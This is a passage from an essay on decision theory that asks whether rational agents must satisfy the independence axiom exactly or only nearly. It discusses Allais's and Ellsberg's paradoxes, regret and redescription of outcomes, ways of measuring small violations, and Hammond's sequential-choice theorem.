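# Must Rational Agents Satisfy the Independence Axiom Exactly, or Is Nearly Enough?

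## The independence axiom and what it means to satisfy it nearly

The independence axiom is a principle of decision theory, which studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, under uncertainty. Suppose an agent prefers gamble A to gamble B, and both are then changed so that each has the same chance of being replaced by a third gamble, C. The axiom requires the agent to prefer the changed A to the changed B. Together with three other axioms, independence yields expected utility theory, on which an agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. According to *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016), that theory dominated the economic analysis of individual choice under risk from the early 1950s to the 1990s.

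Critics have attacked independence for about as long, and the dispute has mostly been about whether a rational agent may violate it at all. But an agent could also violate it only slightly. Whether a slight violation is a small fault, a full one or none depends partly on what counts as slight, which can be defined in several ways.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

In decision theory, a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, which is a list of things that might happen with the chance of each. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a sure thing, which is called a degenerate lottery because it has only one outcome. Two lotteries A and C can be combined into a mixture, ApC, which gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The mixture is also a lottery, since it too gives each outcome some chance.

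John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), derived the expected utility formula from conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed the formula in 1738, but as Fishburn explains in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988), Bernoulli started from the formula and applied it to utilities that had nothing to do with risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained the utilities from the preferences among lotteries, so an agent whose preferences fail the conditions has no utilities of this kind. The version now standard has four conditions.

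Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone choosing between a quiet flat by the park and a small one by the station may violate it. The flats may seem impossible to compare, even after the first landlord takes £5 off the rent. If the person had found the flats equally good, the £5 would have made them prefer the first.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. Because the drinker cares only about taste, they are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet prefer three to one.

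Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse. In Gustafsson's example, A is two candy bars, B is one candy bar and C is sudden death. A person who would accept no risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar violates continuity. Most people who would describe themselves this way still accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to reach the shop. Fishburn regards the axiom more as a concession to the real number system than as a requirement of rationality.

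The fourth axiom, Independence, requires that if A is preferred to B, then ApC is preferred to BpC, for every C and every p above 0. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because the gamble might leave nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because either choice might leave nothing and $3 million is the larger prize. But the second pair of options is what results from giving each option in the first pair a probability of two thirds, with nothing otherwise. The certain million becomes a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the even chance of $3 million becomes a one-in-three chance. The person's preference reverses even though both options changed in the same way, which violates Independence. The best-known objections to the axiom, by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg,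 rest on choices with a similar structure.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use a coin toss to give the usual defence of the axiom. Heads leads to C, and tails leads to A or B, whichever the agent has picked. Suppose the coin has landed but nobody has looked. If it shows heads, the agent's pick made no difference. If it shows tails, the agent is better off with A, which it prefers to B. So the agent should pick A. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the agent's preference between A and B after tails has come up should also determine its choice before the toss. Much of the later controversy is about that assumption.

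An older argument for independence contrasts lotteries with bundles of goods. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, so nobody can value a bundle by valuing its parts separately. But the outcomes of a lottery are mutually exclusive. Nobody receives both A and C, so C cannot raise or lower the value of A as one shoe raises the value of the other. Paul Samuelson, at first a severe critic of expected utility, accepted it in 1950. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, report that the statistician Leonard Savage first swayed him with an argument about betting losses, and that Samuelson then found the point about mutually exclusive outcomes more convincing.

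### From independence to expected utility

In a raffle, the best prize is a week's holiday, followed by a bicycle, a book and nothing. For the agent, a tiny chance of the holiday, with nothing otherwise, is worse than the bicycle, and a near-certain chance is better. By continuity, some chance in between is exactly as good as the bicycle. Suppose that chance is 0.7, and the equivalent chance for the book is 0.2. These numbers will serve as the utilities of the bicycle and the book, with the holiday at 1 and nothing at 0.

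Now consider a ticket with a 0.5 chance of the bicycle, a 0.3 chance of the book and a 0.2 chance of nothing. The bicycle is exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of the holiday. Independence therefore allows a swap: put the 0.7 chance where the bicycle was, leave the rest of the ticket alone, and the new ticket is neither better nor worse than the old. Do the same with the book. The ticket now leads only to the holiday or to nothing, and the chance of the holiday is

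0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41.

So the original ticket is exactly as good as a 0.41 chance of the holiday. Every other ticket reduces to a single number in the same way, and the agent must prefer the ticket with the higher number, which again follows from independence. But 0.41 is also the average of the utilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0, weighted by their chances on the ticket. In general, for outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the value of the lottery is

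U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Fishburn's full proof is similar, but he first uses the axiom for strict preference to derive the rule for swapping equally good lotteries. The values 1 and 0 for the two ends were arbitrary, so the utilities, like temperatures, are fixed only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. The argument also assumes that a lottery ticket whose prize is another ticket is equivalent to a single ticket with the chances multiplied out, but someone who enjoys the suspense of two draws would not treat them as equivalent.

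The other three axioms, with continuity in a slightly stronger form, guarantee a numerical function that ranks the lotteries. But in that function the bicycle might count for much more on one ticket than on another. Adding independence makes the bicycle count for 0.7 on every ticket, whatever else is on it.

For three prizes, the result can be drawn as a triangle with the holiday, the bicycle and nothing at its corners. Each point is a lottery, and the closer it is to a corner, the greater the chance of that prize. If A and B are equally good, independence implies that every mixture of them is as good as either. These mixtures form the straight line from A to B, so lines joining equally good lotteries are straight. They are also parallel, because mixing A and B with the same C in the same proportion gives two equally good lotteries, joined by a shorter segment parallel to the original. The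 agent will therefore always exchange ten percentage points of a chance at the bicycle for seven at the holiday, whether the ticket is almost sure to win something or almost sure to win nothing. If an agent violates independence, some of these lines bend or differ in slope.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state the independence axiom in their book. Fishburn and Wakker trace its first publication to papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed the axiom implicitly by applying mixing to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only if it never matters which member of a class goes into the mixture. They drew a comparison with mass, since the combined weight of two objects stays the same when one is replaced by another of equal mass. Fishburn and Wakker reply that physicists established that fact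 by experiment, whereas the corresponding rule for preferences has no such support.

### Weaker versions, and events without known chances

The axiom as stated above is the strong version. A weaker version requires only that an agent who prefers A to B does not prefer BpC to ApC, so the agent may be indifferent between the mixtures. Gustafsson can defend the weak version with fewer assumptions, but it does not yield expected utility even when the other three axioms hold.

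Some preferences satisfy the weak version of independence but not the strong one. An extreme example is a person who prefers any lottery with no chance of death to any lottery with some chance of it, and is otherwise indifferent. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy continuity trivially because no three lotteries can be strictly ranked from best to worst. They violate strong independence because the person prefers staying at home to a dangerous climb, but is indifferent between the two once each is combined with the same one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. No expected utility function fits these preferences, because any such function would rank a small risk of death above a large one.

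Another version of the axiom concerns indifference and requires that equally good lotteries stay equally good after mixing. Fishburn and Wakker note that this version and the strong version are equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions. I. N. Herstein and John Milnor showed in 1953 that, with a stronger continuity axiom, it is enough to assume the indifference version for fifty-fifty mixtures. These equivalences concern the exact axioms and may not hold when an axiom is satisfied only up to some margin, so anyone who relaxes independence has to choose which version to relax. In *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) choose the indifference version for lotteries and allow the mixing probability to shift slightly.

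So far the probabilities have been known. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage considered events whose probabilities are not given. He introduced what he called the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property, whose appeal depends partly on the outcome of the next presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Republican would win, so he concludes that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Apart from the ordering of preferences, Savage knew of no other principle of decision that "finds such ready acceptance".

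The formal postulate, which Savage numbered P2, looks rather different. When two acts have the same result in some event, that shared result should make no difference to which act the agent prefers, and replacing it with another shared result should leave the preference alone. For example:

| Act | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | theatre ticket | £10 |
| 2 | cinema ticket | £10 |
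| 3 | theatre ticket | £50 |
| 4 | cinema ticket | £50 |

Someone who prefers act 1 to act 2 must prefer act 3 to act 4. The dry-weather column corresponds to C in the axiom for lotteries.

How closely the postulate P2 matches the businessman's reasoning depends on how one defines "preferring f to g if the event happens". Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove that for complete and transitive preferences P2 is equivalent to a rule of case-by-case reasoning much like the businessman's. Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, proves that P2 is strictly stronger than the informal principle. Both results are correct, because Liu requires the preference to hold however one fills in the outcomes for the other event, while Baccelli and Hartmann require it to hold under only a single way of filling them in.

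This matters for a traveller who hates not knowing what to pack and whose destination, the beach or the mountains, depends on a coin toss. The traveller would rather go to the same place on heads and tails than to different places, and so wants the beach on heads if tails means the beach, but the mountains on heads if tails means the mountains. On Liu's definition, the traveller then has no preference given heads. The informal principle therefore does not apply, and the traveller does not break it, but does break P2. So the informal principle, which applies when one would choose the same way in either case, requires less than P2 if some preferences cannot be broken down case by case.

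Fishburn and Wakker show that when probabilities are given, the sure-thing principle amounts to independence and so to expected utility. Without given probabilities, the principle (Savage's P2) is not enough for expected utility, and Savage needed further postulates.

### Description, norm and model

Experiments can show whether people obey independence, but they can't settle on their own whether rationality requires it. Fishburn points out that Bernoulli did not separate these questions, and described his theory both as a procedure everyone could accept and as a match for experience. In 1988 Fishburn wrote that nobody still regarded expected utility as an accurate description of behaviour. Normative theorists still had to separate violations caused by the wording of an experimenter's question from those that intelligent, well-informed people would stand by.

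Whether economists do well to model people as if they obeyed the axiom is a separate question. Chambers and Echenique observe that economists routinely overlook small departures from their predictions. They justify this by arguing that where the departures are small, in a sense they make precise, the standard model is close to one that fits the agent exactly. This helps with forecasting but has no bearing on whether the agent is rational. An insurance company can predict its customers' choices well with a slightly wrong model, and its success doesn't make those choices any more or less reasonable.

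To say that an agent satisfies the axiom "nearly enough", we therefore have to specify a purpose as well as a measure of deviation. A deviation that is harmless when forecasting sales might still be irrational if rationality requires satisfying the axiom exactly.

### Ways of being near

The simplest measure is the smallest number of an agent's choices between lotteries that one would have to discard for the rest to fit expected utility. Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed a measure of this type in 1985 for consumers' purchases. Such a count treats a trivial mistake and a disastrous one alike.

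Another way to measure a violation of independence is by the change in probability that would remove it. Chambers and Echenique take an agent who prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a three-quarters chance of nothing, so the agent violates independence. To measure the violation, they use a version of prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities, with parameters that earlier researchers had estimated from experimental choices. If the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 is raised to 27 per cent, the modelled agent prefers it to the 20 per cent chance of $4,000, so a change of 0.02 removes the violation for these four lotteries. But over all lotteries that give either the best prize or the worst, the same model departs from expected utility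 by up to 0.1, on a scale where the best prize counts as 1 and the worst as 0.

One can also measure a violation of independence in money. Suppose one bet pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $100 if it does not, and a cautious agent, unsure of the odds, values each at $40. A combination of half of each bet pays $50 whatever the weather, so the agent values it at $50. Independence, in the form Chambers and Echenique use for bets on uncertain events, requires the combination to be worth the average of the two values, $40, so the violation is $10. If the agent always goes by the least favourable odds, doubling the stakes doubles the violation to $20.

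Finally, an agent may satisfy the axiom exactly except in some kinds of choice. Several rival theories of choice have this form. Fishburn and Wakker mention theories that keep independence only among equally good lotteries, which preserves the straight lines in the triangle but lets their slopes vary. They also mention theories that keep it only among lotteries that rank their outcomes in the same order. Restricting the axiom in this way doesn't limit how large the violations can be where they occur.

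A single violation can be large by one of these measures and small by another. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $5 million for certain and an even chance of $10 million. Independence requires the agent to stay indifferent when each option has only a half chance of coming about, with nothing otherwise. Instead the agent prefers the half chance of $5 million, and is indifferent only if the other option comes about with probability 0.52, which raises the chance of $10 million from 0.25 to 0.26. If the agent makes no other errors, the count of violations is one, and its size in probability is 0.02. But an extra 0.01 chance of $10 million has an expected value of $100,000. If the prizes had been $5 and $10, the same shift in probability would have been worth ten cents. Another agent might undervalue every fifty-fifty mixture by one cent, and so violate the indifference version of the axiom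 almost everywhere, though never by more than a cent.

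## Judgements about particular choices

Most of the case against independence comes from a few choices. In each, many people hold two preferences that together violate the axiom, and some keep both after they see the conflict. If those people are being reasonable, rationality does not require independence in every case.

### Allais's lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous of these choices in the early 1950s. The columns of the table show the chances, and the rows show what each lottery pays:

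| Lottery | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 89 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble on $5 million | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| 11 per cent chance of $1 million | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| 10 per cent chance of $5 million | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer the sure million to the gamble, although the gamble pays $1.39 million on average. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No expected utility function allows both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring the sure million means that

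u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Preferring the 10 per cent chance of $5 million means that

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1),

which contradicts the earlier result. If nothing counts as 0 and $5 million as 1, a person who takes the sure million must give $1 million a utility above 10/11, or about 0.91. A person who takes the 10 per cent chance of $5 million must give it a utility below 10/11.

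In the table's columns for 1 and 10 per cent, the top two rows are the same as the bottom two. Only the 89 per cent column changes, from $1 million to nothing, and it changes for both options alike. So both times the person is choosing between $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. They have an 11 per cent chance of getting what they choose, and an 89 per cent chance of an outcome that is the same whichever they choose. Independence therefore requires the same choice each time.

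*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on an internet forum, defends the usual choices as rational. When the 89 per cent column pays a million, one option guarantees a million, and anyone who gambles gives up that guarantee. When the column pays nothing, neither option guarantees a prize, and the larger prize is worth one more percentage point of risk. Someone who evaluates each lottery as a whole therefore has a reason for caution in the first case that is missing in the second.

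That is a real argument, but the essay adds a worse one, comparing the shared part of a lottery to a safety net. With a large net, "you can afford to take more risk". The shared part is large when the sure million is on offer and worthless when it isn't, so anyone who followed this advice would gamble in the first case and play safe in the second. Most people do the opposite. Also, unlike a safety net, the shared part doesn't protect the person who loses, since someone who hits the 1 per cent chance of nothing doesn't get the $1 million in the 89 per cent column.

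### The common-ratio choices

The choices between $3,000 and $4,000 that Chambers and Echenique use to measure a violation also go back to Allais. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but when both chances are cut to a quarter, they prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and $4,000 has utility 1, the first choice implies that the utility of $3,000 is above 0.8, and the second implies that it is below 0.8, because a quarter of it must be less than 0.2.

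The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people this problem in *Prospect Theory* (1979), with the prizes in Israeli pounds, and 80 per cent took the sure 3,000 while 65 per cent took the 20 per cent chance of 4,000. The figures Chambers and Echenique give for it, 82 and 83 per cent, come from a different problem in *Prospect Theory*, a scaled-down version of Allais's four lotteries. In that problem, 82 per cent preferred a sure 2,400 pounds to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When Kahneman and Tversky removed the 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options, 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400.

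A typical Israeli family at the time earned about 3,000 pounds a month, so the pattern doesn't depend on life-changing prizes. The defence is much the same as for Allais's lotteries, since only the first choice includes a guaranteed prize.

### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's lotteries have known chances, but in an example by the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, some of the chances are unknown. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball.

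| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. This violates Savage's postulate P2, the formal version of the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and black both pay nothing, and the other two both pay $100. The yellow column should therefore not affect either choice, and without it the two choices are identical.

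No estimate of the chances can explain these preferences. A person who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black seems to think red is more likely than black. But the same person prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow, which makes sense only if black is more likely than red.

The case for these preferences is that the person knows the odds of the bets they choose. Red has a one-in-three chance, and black or yellow has a two-in-three chance. Black alone could have any chance from zero to two thirds, and red or yellow could have any chance from one third to certainty. Someone who judged every bet by the least favourable mix of balls would choose as most people do. Ellsberg (1961) says in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's postulates in such situations, and that their behaviour is "deliberate and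 orderly". Their unwillingness to conform is awkward for Savage, who had asked readers to judge the postulates by whether they wanted to follow them.

The statistician Howard Raiffa replied in 1961 with an example that adds a coin toss. Suppose Ann bets on red if the coin lands heads and on black or yellow if it lands tails. Bob bets on black if it lands heads and on red or yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the colour of the ball, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of $100, so neither plan is better than the other. Yet Ann has the more popular bet whichever way the coin lands. Raiffa's argument is a serious challenge to these preferences, but it assumes that someone who prefers Ann's bet on each side of the coin must prefer her plan before the toss. People who reject the sure-thing principle may reject that assumption too.

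### The parent's coin

The economist Peter Diamond objected to independence in 1967, after John Harsanyi had applied expected utility theory to choices on behalf of a whole society. Diamond compared a policy that certainly benefits one person with one that gives each of two people an even chance of the same benefit, and thought the second better because it treats both people fairly. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina turned the example into a story about a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either.

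The toss is a mixture of two options that the mother finds equally good, so by independence it should be no better than giving the treat to either child outright. Independence also rules out preferring the toss if she thinks it marginally better for her daughter to have the treat than her son, because the daughter likes it more. Mixing each option with an even chance that the daughter gets the treat leaves "the daughter gets it" unchanged and turns "the son gets it" into the coin toss. By independence, the mother should then prefer giving the treat to her daughter outright. If she would still rather toss the coin, no utilities for the two outcomes can represent her preferences, because the average of two numbers is never higher than both of them.

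This example is the hardest of these to dismiss as a mistake, because the mother hasn't misjudged a small probability and doesn't fear a loss. In Machina's story, the child who loses the toss can point out that the mother still prefers tossing a coin to simply handing the item over, and ask her to toss again. She answers that the child has already had a chance. Her reason concerns something that could have happened but didn't, and independence excludes such reasons unless they are counted as part of the outcome.

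### Savage's change of mind

Savage himself made the usual choices when Allais first showed him his two pairs of lotteries, over lunch at a Paris symposium in May 1952. Those choices contradicted the axioms of the theory that Savage presented at the symposium and later published in *The Foundations of Statistics*. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs how he then persuaded himself to change one of his answers.

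In his book Savage used prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million, and imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets. His choice of lottery makes no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100, which correspond to the 89 per cent column, is drawn, so he considered only tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets both of Allais's questions reduce to whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. He found that he would keep the gift, so he stood by his choice of the sure $500,000 but now preferred the 11 per cent chance of $500,000 to the 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. "I have corrected an error", he wrote, though he admitted that his original choices still attracted him.

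Savage illustrated this sort of error with the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling to him. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and he sees that ordering it would be a mistake.

The example is a good parallel, but as Dietrich and colleagues point out, Savage never explains why one comparison is correct and the other mistaken. A charge of $93.85 looks smaller when added to the price of a car than it does on its own, just as the step from an 89 to a 90 per cent chance of winning nothing looks smaller than the step from zero to 1 per cent. Savage's algebra shows only that he had to give up at least one of his preferences. He could also have become consistent by giving up his preference for the sure $500,000.

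Savage settled the matter by applying a rule of reasoning. If he preferred one option on some tickets, and the choice made no difference on the rest, then he preferred that option overall. Dietrich and colleagues argue that he genuinely reasoned his way to consistency, partly because he applied a rule that already seemed right to him and did not start from the belief that rationality required P2. But the rule may not seem right to everyone. A defender of the Allais choices would say that it matters whether the other 89 tickets make the prize certain, and that the rule ignores this.

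Savage also chose how to arrange the tickets. He could have put the 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million on tickets 12 to 21, but then his comparison of tickets 1 to 11 would not have told him what to choose. Someone who cares only about the chances of each prize can treat all such arrangements as equivalent, so Savage was entitled to pick the most convenient. But the arrangement matters to anyone who also cares about what the rejected lottery would have paid on the ticket that came up.

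### Putting regret into the outcome

Perhaps the Allais choices don't violate independence. Someone who turns down a sure million and wins nothing may feel much worse than someone who wins nothing in a lottery they expected to lose. In that case the table is wrong to list both outcomes as $0. The first should be "nothing, with regret at turning down a sure million".

Let r be the utility of that outcome. Preferring the sure million now requires

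0.11u(1) > 0.01r + 0.10u(5),

while the condition for preferring the 10 per cent chance of $5 million stays the same. The two are compatible as long as r is low enough. Suppose again that plain nothing counts as 0 and $5 million as 1. If $1 million counts as 0.9, r must be below −0.1, so the regret must be more than a tenth as bad as winning $5 million is good. If $1 million counts as 0.8, r must be below −1.2, and the regret has to outweigh a $5 million win. The rescue therefore comes with a commitment about how strong the regret would be, and for some people the required amount is hard to believe.

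The common-ratio choices can be treated the same way, since a person who turns down a sure $3,000 may also regret it. The approach works better for the mother's coin. A child who loses a fair toss has less to complain about than a child whom the mother simply passed over, and that difference lies in how she treated the child, whether or not anyone feels bad about it. If she counts the two as different outcomes, she can prefer the toss and still satisfy independence. The approach suits Ellsberg's urn less well. A person who loses a bet on black gets nothing, and so does a person who loses a bet on red. The unease about unknown odds concerns the bet as a whole, so it would have to be counted in every outcome, including the wins.

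Savage's tickets can be used to test whether regret explains the usual Allais choices. Suppose the organisers will announce the winning number. Someone who chose the 10 per cent chance of $5 million and sees ticket 1 come up will know that the other lottery would have paid them $1 million. They then have much the same reason for regret as a person who turned down the sure million. If regret explains the usual choices, the announcement should make the 11 per cent chance of $1 million more attractive. A person whose choices stay the same may simply value certainty, which is a property of the lottery and doesn't depend on what happens after the draw.

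### Can redescription go too far?

If outcomes may include features of the lottery they came from, there is no obvious limit to how finely they can be divided. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem for transitivity in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) sets out his example. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences appear to form a cycle. Maurice explains that staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but respectable when it is Rome, so these are two different outcomes and there is no cycle. But if he may always split outcomes in this way, no set of preferences can violate transitivity.

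Independence can lose its content just as easily if we label every outcome with the lottery it came from. "Nothing, from the gamble on $5 million" and "nothing, from the 10 per cent chance of $5 million" are then different outcomes. Suppose we give each lottery a number that reflects its place in the agent's ranking, however odd that ranking is, and let the utility of each outcome be the number of its lottery. The expected utility of every lottery is then its own number, so the agent maximises expected utility whatever they prefer.

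Broome proposed two ways to prevent this. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction but holds that rationality requires indifference between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. Gustafsson adopts a similar rule in *Money-Pump Arguments*, on which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for sure and getting the other for sure.

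Followers of David Hume cannot easily accept any of these rules. Hume held that it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. On a moderate version of this view, rationality can rule out inconsistent combinations of preferences but not a single preference. But a rule that requires Maurice to be indifferent between two ways of staying home rules out a single preference. Broome concluded that moderate Humeans must either give up their view or accept that rationality doesn't constrain people's choices at all.

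In 1996 James Dreier suggested a way out, which is to ask whether Maurice really makes his distinction rather than whether it is rational. Would Maurice prefer staying home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering? Nobody can offer him that choice, but he can say what he would prefer. Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. In Rome she becomes homesick if she knows that she could have stayed at home. She would choose the mountain over her home whatever else was on offer, so she fails Dreier's test, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. The test would have to cover Rome as well as home, and in a more complex problem it might have to cover every option. In the Allais case, though, we can at least sensibly ask whether the person would pay something to lose without having turned down a sure million.

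Even a legitimate distinction between outcomes causes trouble for the theory. The derivation of expected utility assumes that any prize can be moved from one lottery to another, but "nothing, with regret at losing a sure million" can't be a prize in a lottery for someone who never refused a sure million. Gustafsson handles a similar difficulty in the mountaineering example by describing the outcome by a feature that can occur in any choice. "Staying home and not being a coward" is something a person could choose over a mountain. For Allais, the matching description would be "nothing, with a feeling of regret this strong".

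### Do the limits assume the answer?

Gustafsson thinks a person may care about being a coward, and so allows the two ways of staying home to differ in that respect. Mamou takes Broome's rule to imply that the two are the same outcome. The rules are almost identical, so the disagreement must come from prior views about what it is rational to care about.

Whether the usual Allais choices are rational also depends on a judgement about regret. If a person may rationally care about the regret of losing a sure million, then getting nothing after turning down the million is a different outcome from getting nothing otherwise, and the usual choices can satisfy independence. If rationality requires indifference to that regret, the two outcomes are the same and the usual choices violate the axiom.

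This does not make the limits circular, because Gustafsson's rule compares sure prospects and does not refer to mixtures. One can often apply it without any opinion about independence. For example, nobody has a reason to care whether a losing ticket had an odd or an even number. Regret is painful, and most people would agree that a person may want to avoid it.

The difficult case is a person who expects no regret but still minds giving up certainty. To call that person irrational, one has to say that losing certainty is not a legitimate thing to mind. The natural reason is that tickets that didn't come up should not affect how one values the ticket that did. But anyone who accepts this already accepts most of the case for independence. Broome's and Gustafsson's limits can therefore keep independence from becoming empty, but they give a person who values certainty for its own sake no new reason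 to obey it.

### The weight of intuitions

A single violation is enough to refute the claim that every rational agent satisfies independence, but it has to be reasonable, not merely common. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 82 per cent chose the sure 2,400 pounds, but nobody asked them whether they thought this was consistent with their other choice. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whose view Dietrich and colleagues discuss, offers a better test. He calls behaviour rational for a person if that person would not want to change it after seeing it analysed. By this definition, Savage's first answers were irrational for Savage, but the same answers are rational for anyone who sees his table of tickets and still would not change them. That may be right, but it means that the cases cannot show what rationality requires of everyone.

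Intuitions about the lotteries also conflict. Savage preferred the 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million when he read the problem as a list of percentages, but the 11 per cent chance of $500,000 when he read it as a table of tickets. He trusted the preference he formed from the table, but someone who thinks that the table hides the importance of certainty will trust the one formed from the percentages. An appeal to intuition can't settle which of them is right, because an intuition supports each view.

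The cases also do not all support the same weaker axiom. A theory can allow the Allais choices and still hold that a mixture is never better than both of its parts, but the mother's preference for tossing a coin violates even that condition.

Judgements about particular choices give little support to the idea that small violations are acceptable. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents reacted to a difference of 100 pounds and one percentage point in much the same way as other people react to the millions in Allais's choices. People who find the Allais choices reasonable defend them on the ground that certainty or regret matters, and that defence would be no better if the choices came closer to expected utility. Savage's car buyer goes wrong by thinking that $93.85 is small compared with the price of a car. Gustafsson accepts that the Allais and Ellsberg preferences seem rational, but argues against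 them on the ground that a person who holds them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

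## Sequential-choice arguments against violators

An agent who violates independence loses nothing in a single choice between two lotteries, because they take the one they prefer. Gustafsson's objection depends on a series of choices with chance events in between, which decision theorists draw as a tree. The agent picks the next branch at a decision node, and a die roll or coin flip determines it at a chance node. The agent knows the whole tree in advance.

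Take the person from Gustafsson's example of independence, and call her Dana. Let A be a sure $1 million, B an even chance of $3 million, and C nothing. If p is two thirds, ApC is a two-in-three chance of $1 million and BpC is a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Dana prefers A to B, but BpC to ApC.

### Hammond's theorem

Suppose someone rolls a die for Dana. If it shows 5 or 6, she gets nothing. If it shows 1 to 4, she chooses between A and B. Before the roll, she plans to choose B, because she prefers a 2/3 chance of B (BpC) to a 2/3 chance of A (ApC). But if the die shows a 3, she can have either A or B for certain, and she prefers A.

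Separability and dynamic consistency together rule this out. Separability requires Dana to choose at the decision node as she would if the tree began there. A 5 or a 6 is no longer possible, so what she would have received then should not count, and she should choose A. Dynamic consistency requires her to carry out the plan she judged best at the start. If she is going to choose A, she must have judged that plan best, so she must prefer ApC to BpC. Independence requires the same preference, and the reasoning works for any prizes and any p above 0.

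In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved a general theorem of this kind in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. His conditions require that, in every finite decision tree, an agent behave in any part of the tree as it would if that part were the whole tree. The agent's behaviour must also depend only on which lotteries it can reach, so that two trees offering the same lotteries lead to the same results. In Dana's case, this second requirement, which Hammond calls consequentialism, makes a die roll followed by a choice equivalent to a direct choice between ApC and BpC.

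Behaviour that meets these conditions must follow a complete and transitive preference ordering that satisfies independence, and any such ordering produces behaviour that meets them. Adding continuity gives expected utility. Hammond has to exclude branches with probability zero. Otherwise p could be 0, both mixtures would be C, and the agent would have to be indifferent between any A and B.

Other writers use "consequentialism" to mean separability itself. Hill's *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2020) defines it as ignoring the history in the tree when deciding at any node. The philosopher Edward McClennen, in the chapter *Consequentialist constructions* of his 1990 book, finds that Hammond's framework is closely related to four conditions that include dynamic consistency and separability.

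The word makes the premise sound safer than it is. The philosopher Isaac Levi explains that Hammond hoped to resolve much of the dispute about independence by drawing out the implications of an "almost unquestioned" hypothesis, that we value acts by their consequences. But someone can accept that hypothesis and still think it matters whether a risk comes before or after a choice.

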